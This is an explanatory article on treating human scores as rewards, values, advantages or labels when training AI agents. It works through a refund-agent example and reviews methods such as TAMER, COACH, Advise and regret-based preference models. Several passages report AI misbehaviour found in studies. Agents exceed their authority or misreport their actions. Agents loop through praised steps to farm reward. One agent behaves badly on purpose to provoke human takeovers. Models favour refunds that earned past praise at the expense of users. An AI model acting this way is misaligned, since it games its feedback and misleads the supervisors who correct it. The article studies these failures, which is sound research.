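# Human feedback as a value estimate for AI actions in delegated decisions

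## Delegated decisions and where a human score enters

Human feedback, in machine learning, is a person's judgement of what an AI system did or proposes to do. This judgement, or score, can be a number, a thumbs up or down, an approval or refusal, or a choice between two options. When people delegate decisions to an AI system, the system picks the action and a human supervisor can score it. Developers can then treat the score as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run, and train the system to prefer actions that score well. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the source of such estimates is called the critic. The critic is usually software, but a person can also fill this role, using their own knowledge and sometimes making mistakes.

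Such decisions now come up every day in customer service. Amazon sells companies a contact-centre product whose AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) can check an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund. According to *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026), the agent passes a case to a human only when the refund exceeds a limit the company has set or the case needs human judgement.

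### What a person hands over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as splitting a job into parts and also transferring authority and responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for the outcome. The paper lists features of a task that affect how much oversight it needs, including how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone. Refunds are hard to verify, since the retailer may never learn whether a claim was honest, and hard to undo once the money has been paid.

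The person who delegates also hands over discretion, whether or not they mean to. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people delegate in short, vague instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide what to report back. They ran a classifier over 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, and it flagged 4,367 in which an agent had departed from its user's expectations, for instance by exceeding its authority or misreporting its own actions. (People post about what annoys them, so the count does not measure how often agents go wrong.)

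Better instructions help up to a point. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade agents' work, includes eight rules for a retailer's refund agent. Among other things, the agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before any money moves, and refund exactly the authorised amount. An agent that breaks one of these rules has clearly made a mistake. But the rules mostly govern procedure. They do not settle how much proof is enough when some is missing, or how much goodwill the retailer should risk to catch a false claim. Those questions are left to the retailer's refund policy, which will also have gaps.

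Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why the gaps are hard to close by comparing AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and people can rarely write one. Drafters fail to think of some circumstances, find others too expensive to work out, and omit others because no court could verify them. Even a simple promise to deliver peas on Tuesday for a fixed price omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. A reward function, the formula that sets an AI system's reward for each action in each situation, has similar gaps for much the same reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and adds that human values are hard to translate into such a formula.

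Some contracts leave gaps on purpose because the parties expect someone with better information, such as a judge, to fill them when a dispute arises. A supervisor who scores an action plays a similar role. For example, nobody has to state in advance how much proof a refund requires, as long as a supervisor can look at a particular claim and say whether the agent handled it well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is an empirical assumption, and there is some evidence for it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents which learned Atari games from human feedback outperformed the people who trained them.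 Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be no easier than finding it. A refund decision with three options is close to this exception, so the supervisor's advantage has to come from knowing something the agent does not, or from seeing the agent's reasons, which are usually easier to check than to produce.

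### The refund claim in numbers

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The message includes a photograph but no receipt. The refund agent can refund now, ask for a receipt, or refuse.

The agent's **policy** is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule can be random. The agent currently refunds such claims with probability 0.5, asks for a receipt with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.2.

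The **reward** of an action is how good its immediate result is, leaving out whatever follows. Refunding now has a reward of 3, because the customer is happy and the case closes. Asking for a receipt has a reward of -1, because it irritates the customer and takes time. Refusing has a reward of 0.

The **value** of an action is the expected total of present and later rewards after taking it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Refunding immediately has a value of only 2, since some of these claims are false and easy refunds attract more false claims. Asking for a receipt has a value of 6, because an honest customer usually finds the receipt, gets the money and comes back to the shop, while a dishonest one tends to give up. Refusing has a value of -4, because honest customers then shop elsewhere.

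In symbols, s is the situation, a is the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The value of an action is Q(s, a). The policy's average value in the situation is V(s), and the **advantage** A(s, a) of an action is how far its value lies above or below that average. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write the two relations as follows, with the sum running over all available actions:

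V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

For the kettle, V = (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × -4) = 2, which gives these advantages:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Value (Q) | Advantage (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.3 | -1 | 6 | +4 |
| Refuse | 0.2 | 0 | -4 | -6 |

Refunding now has a value of 2 and an advantage of 0, because 2 is also the average value of what the agent does in this situation.

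The example makes two simplifications. It gives equal weight to rewards whenever they arrive, whereas textbook definitions usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward next month counts for less than one today. It also assumes that every later decision is optimal, such as somebody reading the receipt when it arrives and paying. The values 2, 6 and -4 therefore stay fixed when the agent's policy changes, while V and the advantages change. In the more general definition that MacGlashan and colleagues use, the agent follows its current policy after the action, so never reading the receipts it asked for would lower the value of asking.

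Of the three actions, refunding has the highest reward and asking for a receipt the lowest, but asking has the highest value. A supervisor who scores the customer's immediate reaction will therefore favour the refund. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested because its stored experience links refunds with positive feedback. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and gave the cases to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of the cases, top models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that matched past success at the expense of the user or the business. Because the researchers constructed the histories themselves, this figure measures how readily models follow misleading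 feedback, but not how often they would encounter it in real use.

### Act, score, adjust, repeat

Actor-critic methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms with two components. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes it, those estimates supply the direction in which to move the policy's parameters. One round goes like this:

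1. The agent meets a situation and its policy selects an action.
2. The critic scores the action.
3. The algorithm makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Bigger scores produce bigger changes.
4. The next case arrives, and the agent faces it with the adjusted policy.

The score in the second step can be the value Q or the advantage A. On average both lead to the same adjustment, but zero is more useful on the advantage scale because it separates better-than-average actions from worse ones. With raw values, every refund would make further refunds more likely because its value of 2 is positive. Only the larger adjustments from asking for receipts would correct this, over many cases.

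Suppose the agent stores a preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax rule, which raises e to the power of each preference and divides each result by the total. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the change in each preference is a step size times the action's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 0.5, the preference for refunding does not change, the preference for asking rises by 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6, and the preference for refusing falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.6. After this one round, the probabilities of refunding, asking and refusing go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.432, 0.473 and 0.095.

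V rises from 2 to about 3.3. Refunding now still has a value of 2, but this is below the new policy's average, so its advantage has dropped from 0 to about -1.3. The next round will therefore make refunds rarer.

If the critic had scored immediate rewards instead, subtracting the policy's average reward of 1.2 would have given refunding now a score of +1.8, asking for a receipt -2.2 and refusing -1.2. The same loop would then have trained the agent to give refunds, with nothing inside the loop to reveal a problem.

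### Where a person fits into the loop

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that uses a trainer's feedback in place of the critic's estimate. If the score stands for an advantage, a supervisor who sees the refund agent ask for a receipt might enter +4. Researchers disagree about what people's scores express.

This is the most direct use of a human score, but Leike and colleagues object that value and advantage scores require the supervisor to know roughly what the best behaviour would be. The supervisor also has to work out which action led to which later results, which is called credit assignment. A person who gives "ask for a receipt" a 6 has already foreseen the receipt, the payment and the customer's return. Leike and colleagues would rather have people evaluate outcomes and leave credit assignment to the algorithm. The earlier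 claim that judging is easier than doing may well hold for finished outcomes, but scoring an action's value in advance requires a forecast.

**The person's scores can train a critic.** A retailer with thousands of claims a day cannot have someone score each one. It can collect scores on a sample, fit a model that predicts the score of a new case, and use the model as the critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers methods in which the agent does not have to wait for the human, who need not always be present. Most of that work fits a model of reward and leaves the learning algorithm to work out the long-run consequences. A model fitted to value scores would estimate those consequences directly, but it would also learn the supervisors' errors.

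*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a version of this in customer support. During a live conversation, the system shows a staff member two possible replies. The staff member picks the better one, records whether they used it, comments on it, judges whether the background information behind it was relevant, and adds anything missing. A human expert and a language model then check these annotations for conflicts before they go into the next round of training. Staff score replies as part of their ordinary work, which keeps the cost down, but they do it while serving a customer.

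**The person can be a gate**, approving or refusing an action the agent proposes before it runs. Amazon's refund limits work this way for large sums. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies disclose which decisions they reserve for humans, such as those about large training runs or shutting down AI agents. It also proposes that they disclose how they prevent the people in charge from approving agents' proposals without scrutiny.

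A gate blocks bad actions, but it doesn't improve the policy unless someone feeds the refusals back into training. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions while the agent is learning. Those blocked actions then serve as training data for a classifier that can detect and block such actions in the person's place.

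An approval also doesn't show that the proposed action was the best one available. Suppose the agent proposes to refund the kettle now, and the supervisor asks only whether this would do more good than harm. The refund has a value of 2, so the supervisor approves it, but nobody has compared it with asking for a receipt, which is worth 6. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes the general problem using the economists' distinction between formal and real authority: a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off.

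Anyone who uses a human score as a critic, as training data or as a gate therefore has to establish whether it measures the immediate result, the long-run value, or how the action compares with what the agent usually does. They also need to know how far to trust the rater, and how to check the score before a mistake does serious damage.

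## Learning from scores given to single actions

A supervisor watches the refund agent ask for a receipt and enters a score of 4. How the training software uses that score to change the agent's behaviour depends on what the 4 means. Researchers have built learning rules on four interpretations: the score is a reward to add to other rewards, an estimate of the action's value, an estimate of its advantage, or a possibly mistaken label marking the action as right. The main methods date from 2009 to 2017 and come from work on simple games and small robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training methods behind current language models, places two of them, TAMER and COACH, at the origin of the field.

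### Scores as rewards to add up

The first reading needs no new algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a total of rewards, so the software can put the human score where the reward would go. If h is the score for the latest action, s the situation in which the agent took it and s′ the situation that followed, an actor-critic algorithm computes

δ = h + γV(s′) - V(s)

Here V is a software critic's running estimate of the total score still to come, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the discount factor. The algorithm adds a fraction of δ to V(s) and another fraction of δ to the agent's preference for the action. An action that earns no praise can still become more likely if it leads to situations where praise is common.

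This causes trouble because people praise progress. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes an owner who wants a dog to walk up a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog ends up indoors if it treats the biscuits as information about the route, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it keeps going back and walking up the path again, because entering the house ends the supply.

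The refund agent could do the same. Suppose its supervisor gives +1 for every sensible question to the customer and +3 for settling the claim. Asking one question and then settling earns 4 points, while asking six and then settling earns 9. An agent that never settles can keep earning points as long as the customer keeps replying. Each score is reasonable as a comment on a single action, but when the scores are added up, the agent gets more points for delaying the settlement.

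Ho and colleagues tested whether people score this way. Online participants rated single steps by 24 virtual dogs on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, and judged whether a dog would like certain mixtures of scolding and praise. Of 39 participants, 36 gave scores that would let a dog walk in a circle and end up with a net reward, by the participant's own judgement. About as many did so in a repeat experiment whose scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, or only words.

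Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured the damage to learning. They used records of 19 people training a simulated car to climb out of a valley to model each person's scores, then trained new agents to maximise the scores the models predicted. With γ = 1, which counts distant praise as much as immediate praise, the agents performed as badly as possible under all 19 models. These agents still collected more predicted praise per attempt than agents that considered only the next score.

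The 19 people had trained a short-sighted agent, and might have scored a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained a robot live in a small grid world, with γ set at one of five levels. Success again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one loop of actions with a positive total reward. Some trainers tried to adapt. One reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

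Setting γ at or near 0 removes the incentive to loop but also stops the agent from planning ahead. The alternative is to keep counting scores after the agent reaches the goal. When Knox and Stone returned the robot to the start and let its scores accumulate across attempts, reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise, and agents with γ = 0.99 learned well. The problem partly returned when the agent mainly updated its estimates for nearby situations, as many practical algorithms do.

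A related failure can occur when the score records a supervisor's intervention. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as simulated driving, where a person can take over the controls at any time. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a reward of +1 for each step the human controlled, to mark the human's actions as good. The agent learned to behave badly all the time, because that made the human take over and earned more reward. A refund agent that earned a point for every proposal its supervisor corrected would likewise have an incentive to propose bad refunds.

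Treating scores as rewards sometimes works. Zhang and colleagues describe an actor-critic system that used human feedback of +0.5 or -0.5 as its reward and learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent. This approach is most dangerous when the agent can repeat a praised step indefinitely and finishing the job ends the praise.

### Scores as values to act on: TAMER

Five years before their study of loops, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The agent predicts the trainer's score for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without adding scores up. They argued that this is enough because an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before scoring it, and so has already done the credit assignment.

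Write Ĥ(s, a) for the predicted score of action a in situation s. In the simplest version, with a separate prediction for each action, one round is:

error = h - Ĥ(s, a)

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + step size × error

next action = the a with the largest Ĥ(s, a)

This resembles the retailer's plan of fitting a critic to a sample of scores, except that TAMER has no separate policy to improve. The agent acts directly on the predicted scores, which don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the actions correctly.

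In the refund example, entering an action's true value can keep the agent from finding the best action. Suppose every prediction starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the agent refunds the first claim. The supervisor enters the true value, 2, and the prediction for refunding rises to 1. The other two predictions are still 0, so the agent refunds the next claim too. The prediction climbs towards 2, and the agent never tries asking for a receipt, which is worth 6. If the supervisor instead enters -4, the gap between refunding and the best action, the prediction drops to -2 and the agent tries something else.

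Knox and Stone found that the TAMER agent explored enough in their tasks by always taking the action with the highest predicted score, because a good trainer punishes any undesired action until another action's predicted score is higher. They add that the agent needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know about an action or its value. As value estimates, TAMER's scores are therefore low for any action short of the desired one.

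Agents learned quickly from trainers who behaved this way. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best comparable method that learned step by step needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Methods that searched directly over whole policies learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, more than the human-trained agents did. In the simulated car task, TAMER agents beat standard learners early on, but a well-tuned standard learner caught up after about five attempts. The four car trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

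TAMER ignores a score of zero, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped scoring. It also assumes that the trainer can judge an action soon after seeing it, and Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden or delayed results to future work. Office decisions about refunds have delayed results, because the supervisor scores the request for a receipt before knowing whether the customer will come back.

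Reviewers disagree about how to classify TAMER. Zhang and colleagues class its scores as values, whereas *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the agent replaces the task's reward with predicted human reward. Both descriptions are defensible because, with γ = 0, later rewards don't count and an action's reward equals its value.

Peng and colleagues also solved their takeover problem by using values instead of rewards. Whenever the human stepped in, they set the target value of the human's action to +1 and the target value of the agent's replaced action to -1. Ordinary value learning then spread these values to earlier situations without any reward. The replaced action keeps its low value however often it brings the human in, so the agent no longer gains by provoking a takeover.

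### Scores as advantages: COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues questioned an assumption made by TAMER and several other methods, that a person's score for an action does not depend on what the agent usually does. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some forbidden squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers compared the scores participants gave its first step, on a scale from -50 to 50.

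Participants gave that step an average score of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, -18.3 if it had been passable, and -10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical in each case, so the difference came from the dog's history.

An advantage has this property, so COACH treats the score as one. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α for the step size and f for the score, the update is

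Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the scores equal advantages on average, the process converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

For the refund agent, the parameters are the three preferences (also called logits) behind its probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a softmax policy, the gradient is 1 - π(a | s) for the action taken and minus the action's probability for each of the others. With α = 0.5, if the agent asks for a receipt and receives a score of +4, the preference for asking rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.4. The table gives the changes for every action the agent might take, with the same α and exact advantages as scores.

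| Action taken | Probability | Score | Change in "refund" | Change in "ask" | Change in "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.3 | +4 | -1.0 | +1.4 | -0.4 |
| Refuse | 0.2 | -6 | +1.5 | +0.9 | -2.4 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | | 0 | +0.6 | -0.6 |

The bottom row is the expected step, the same one that raised V from 2 to about 3.3 in the earlier example. Single steps can differ from it a lot. Punishing one refusal raises the preference for refunding by 1.5, more than it raises the preference for asking, because the rule lowers the preference for refusing and adds most of that amount to the actions the agent already chooses often. The preference for refunding stays the same only on average over many claims.

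Interpreting feedback as an advantage also matches three habits of animal trainers. They praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, react more strongly to bigger improvements, and reward a half-right action at first but punish it later. As the refund agent comes to ask for receipts every time, V likewise approaches 6 and the advantage of asking shrinks to 0.

Real people's feedback matches the advantage only approximately. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet the group whose dog had always been passable gave it -18.3. Perhaps they were annoyed that their training had made no difference. Ho and colleagues found feedback that was too high instead when people trained a dog that improved over several days. Praise declined as the dog got better, but after seven flawless days the correct steps before the goal still earned about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of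 1. People clearly take the learner's current behaviour into account, but less exactly than the formula requires.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a game controller to give scores of +1, +4 or -1. The software matched each score to the action about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time, and also gave some credit to the actions before it. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between two objects. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined skills. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because one of the researchers did the training and the comparison was qualitative.

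The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predict that the gradient in COACH's standard rule would make a settled policy hard to correct. If the refund agent refunds 99% of claims and a supervisor scores one of those refunds -4, the standard rule lowers the preference for refunding by 0.5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. Najar and colleagues' rule omits the gradient factor, here 0.01, so the same score would lower the preference by 2. They did not test the two rules against each other.

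The direct rule has its own drawback. If a generous supervisor adds 3 points to every score, the extra points favour whichever action the agent takes most often. Under the standard rule, they would cancel out on average because the gradient terms for the different actions balance.

### When advantage scores go out of date

The expected step lowers the advantage of every action by about 1.3, including refunding. Asking for a receipt drops from +4 to +2.7, and refusing drops from -6 to -7.3. The supervisor's original scores are now out of date, even though the kettle, the customer and the shop haven't changed.

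If all three scores are equally old, this does little harm. They are all too high by 1.3, and COACH's standard rule cancels a shared error on average, just as it cancels the generous supervisor's extra points. This works only if the agent draws its actions from the current policy and the values themselves have not changed.

Mixing scores given at different times causes the damage. An early refund agent might refuse 90% of these claims and split the rest evenly between refunding and asking for a receipt. Its average value is -3.2, so a supervisor who sees it refund a kettle gives +5.2 for a big improvement. Months later, the agent asks for a receipt 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions. Its average is now 5.3, so asking gets only +0.7. If the retailer fits a critic to both scores together, refunding looks much better than asking, although it is worth 4 points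 less.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem on the robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many quick rewards that added up to a large score. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it then moved forward, because the small new score had pulled the predicted score for staying still below the one for moving forward. COACH avoids this problem because any positive score strengthens the action.

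COACH avoids stale scores by using each one as it arrives and then discarding it. A retailer that wants to reuse expensive human judgements has to keep them, but it can record which version of the agent each score refers to. If it also knows that version's average value, it can correct the score by adding the average back. The old +5.2 then becomes 5.2 - 3.2 = 2, the true value of refunding. This correction fails if the agent now behaves differently after the scored action, for example because it has stopped reading the receipts it asks for.

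### Scores as fallible labels: Advise

The fourth reading uses only the sign of the score, not its size. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each piece of feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action, and assumes the label is correct with probability C. Its algorithm, Advise, uses an action's labels to calculate the probability that the action is the best one.

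Suppose an action has n "right" and m "wrong" labels. If it really is the best action, the probability of getting those labels is proportional to Cⁿ(1 - C)ᵐ. If it isn't, the two exponents change places. Starting from even odds and writing Δ for n - m, Bayes' rule gives

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 - C)^Δ)

With an accuracy of C = 0.8 and two more "right" than "wrong" labels, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Only the difference counts, so five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give the same result as two "right" labels alone. The result also depends heavily on accuracy. At C = 0.55, the same difference of two gives 0.60, and at C = 0.5, where the supervisor is guessing, any number of labels gives 0.5.

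Griffith and colleagues then assume that each situation has exactly one best action, so a "right" for one action also counts against the others. They multiply the resulting probabilities by the agent's own estimates and rescale the products to add up to 1. If the refund agent treats its current 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the chances that each action is best, two net "right" labels for asking change them to about 0.09, 0.87 and 0.04. This change is much larger than COACH's expected step because the labels are treated as evidence about which action is best, and no step size limits their effect.

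The researchers tested Advise in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose accuracy and frequency they could control. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the score of the same learner without a teacher. A learner that added the feedback to the game's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher's accuracy fell to 55%, Advise was still slightly better than no teacher in both games. Two rival methods did better than Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher was right 80% of the time and commented on half the actions. The learner that added feedback to the reward sometimes went round in circles, as in the biscuit example, and in Pac-Man it moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away.

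Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true accuracy was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating accuracy can worsen the final policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

The model of error is a more serious weakness for delegated decisions. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that random noise sometimes flips the label. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but a supervisor who wrongly believes that quick refunds are best will make the same mistake each time. At C = 0.8, each net label multiplies the odds by 4, so five mistaken labels produce odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong action.

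Supervisors also have to label actions by the standard that Advise assumes. A supervisor may mark a refund "right" because it was acceptable, but Advise treats the mark as meaning that no other action was better. The labels may also go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. In principle they should not, because the best action does not depend on what the agent currently does, but participants in the dog study gave the same step a positive or negative score depending on the dog's past behaviour.

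### Direct scoring in recent systems

Much of today's feedback training for language models grew out of work in which people compare two stretches of behaviour. People still score single actions where they can watch an agent work, mostly with robots and games. Some products, such as the code editor Cursor, learn from users' reactions to single outputs.

Robot researchers often combine scores with corrections. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm with a rule much like COACH's, which multiplies each action's log-probability by a label q. The label is 1 while the robot is doing well and 0 once the teacher marks the movement as bad. Actions that the teacher corrects by hand get extra weight because they are rarer. The robot learned manipulation tasks from camera images in less than an hour. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for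 Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) finds such combinations promising and notes that scores let an expert keep bad actions out of the training data.

Labels of 0 or 1 suit demonstrations better than they suit choices among acceptable options. If a supervisor gave the refund agent 1 for refunding, 1 for asking for a receipt and 0 for refusing, COACH's expected step would raise the preference for refunding by 0.05 and for asking by 0.03. The agent would refuse less often, but it would shift towards refunding faster than towards asking, because it already refunded more often.

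Researchers are also still studying the tendency to praise too much. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines this tendency in TAMER-style training and how it relates to a robot's appearance.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses changing standards. It builds on GUIDE, a system in which a person scores an agent continuously and the software uses the scores directly as reward, with good results on difficult visual tasks. GUIDE also fits a model to the scores so that training can continue after the person leaves. That model predicts a fixed number for each moment, which works badly when the person becomes stricter over time. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore converts scores given within a short time window into preferences, recording only which behaviour the person rated higher. In the refund example, this would remove the error caused by mixing old and new scores. The early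 supervisor would have given +5.2 for refunding and +9.2 for asking, and the later one -3.3 and +0.7, so asking ranks first within either period.

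## Learning from comparisons: outcomes or decision quality

Most human feedback for language models comes from raters who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, without scoring either. This avoids some of the problems with single scores, because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better. But software that learns from these choices needs a preference model, a formula for how likely a person is to pick each option, and researchers disagree about what people compare. The usual assumption is that people compare the results they see, while a newer one is that they compare the quality of the decisions.

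### Two formulas for the same choice

Both models apply to segments, which are stretches of behaviour containing one or more actions. The partial-return model adds up the rewards in each segment and ignores whatever happens after it ends. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^-(R₁ - R₂))

This is a logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first pulls ahead.

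Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the alternative. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, assuming the best decisions from then on. With a star for "under the best policy", the regret of a segment is

regret = Σ [V\*(s) - Q\*(s, a)] = -Σ A\*(s, a)

and the probability of a choice is

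P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^-(regret₂ - regret₁))

A\* is the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others, unlike the advantage in COACH, which can be positive.

In the refund example, the best action is to ask for a receipt, so V\* is 6. The optimal advantages are 2 - 6 = -4 for refunding now, 0 for asking and -10 for refusing. If supervisors compare refunding now with asking, the rewards are 3 and -1, a gap of 4, so the partial return model predicts that 1 / (1 + e^-4), or 98%, of them prefer the refund. The regrets are 4 and 0, so the regret model predicts that only 2% do.

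| Choice | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Refund now over asking for a receipt | 98% | 2% |
| Refund now over refusing | 95% | 99.8% |
| Refuse over asking for a receipt | 73% | under 0.01% |

The exact percentages depend on the units. If every number in the example were a quarter as large, the first row would be 73% and 27%, so researchers usually fit a scaling factor to the data before comparing the models.

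The models disagree here because the comparison stops early. When an action has only one possible result, regret equals the value of the starting situation minus both the segment's total reward and the value of the situation at the end. Asking for a receipt has a reward of -1 but leaves a claim worth 7, while refunding has a reward of 3 but leaves the shop with an expected loss of 1. If nothing depended on chance and the supervisor compared both cases all the way to the end, the sums would include these later rewards and the two models would agree.

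The two models also differ in how they treat luck. If a lottery ticket wins, partial return counts buying it as a good decision, while the regret model still counts it as a bad one because it values the purchase by its average payoff over all possible draws.

The advantages of refunding and asking differ by 4, whether they are measured against the agent's current policy or the best one. So, unlike COACH's scores, a choice between the two actions does not go out of date as long as their values stay the same.

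### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned these amounts and drove the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, each time choosing the route they preferred or answering "same" or "can't tell". After removing people who scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

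Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted people's choices, and it is lower when the model gave higher probability to the options they chose. Guessing at 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. The difference is modest, with partial return giving the chosen option a typical (geometric average) probability of about 54% and regret about 57%.

A second test was a more direct check of whether people consider the future. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return cannot explain.

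The researchers also used the choices to learn a reward function and computed the best policy for it. When they split the data into sets of about 90 choices or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With sets of about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. If anything, the comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than a van moving at random.

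Partial return has another problem. Even if people followed it perfectly, their choices might not contain enough information to identify the best policy. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, someone who always chooses the larger reward prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, so no number of these choices would be enough to determine whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that enough choices based on regret always identify the best policies. In this example, a person judging by regret would prefer the gamble if the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action if the prize is 9.

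*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) collected new data on similar games, mainly to test whether training or a differently worded question could make people follow a chosen model. The untrained participants also leaned towards regret. In a spaceship game, the regret model described untrained people better than the partial return model described people who had just practised judging by partial return. Each group had only ten people.

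Neither set of results establishes how people treat luck. In the original game every move had a certain result, so judging a decision was the same as judging the position it led to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated the two by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They asked one group which path reflected better decision-making and another which path they would prefer to start with. The first question had no significant effect. The second was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but its only significant effect was to shift choices towards the regret model. People clearly look beyond the rewards in a segment, but there is much less evidence that they discount good and bad luck.

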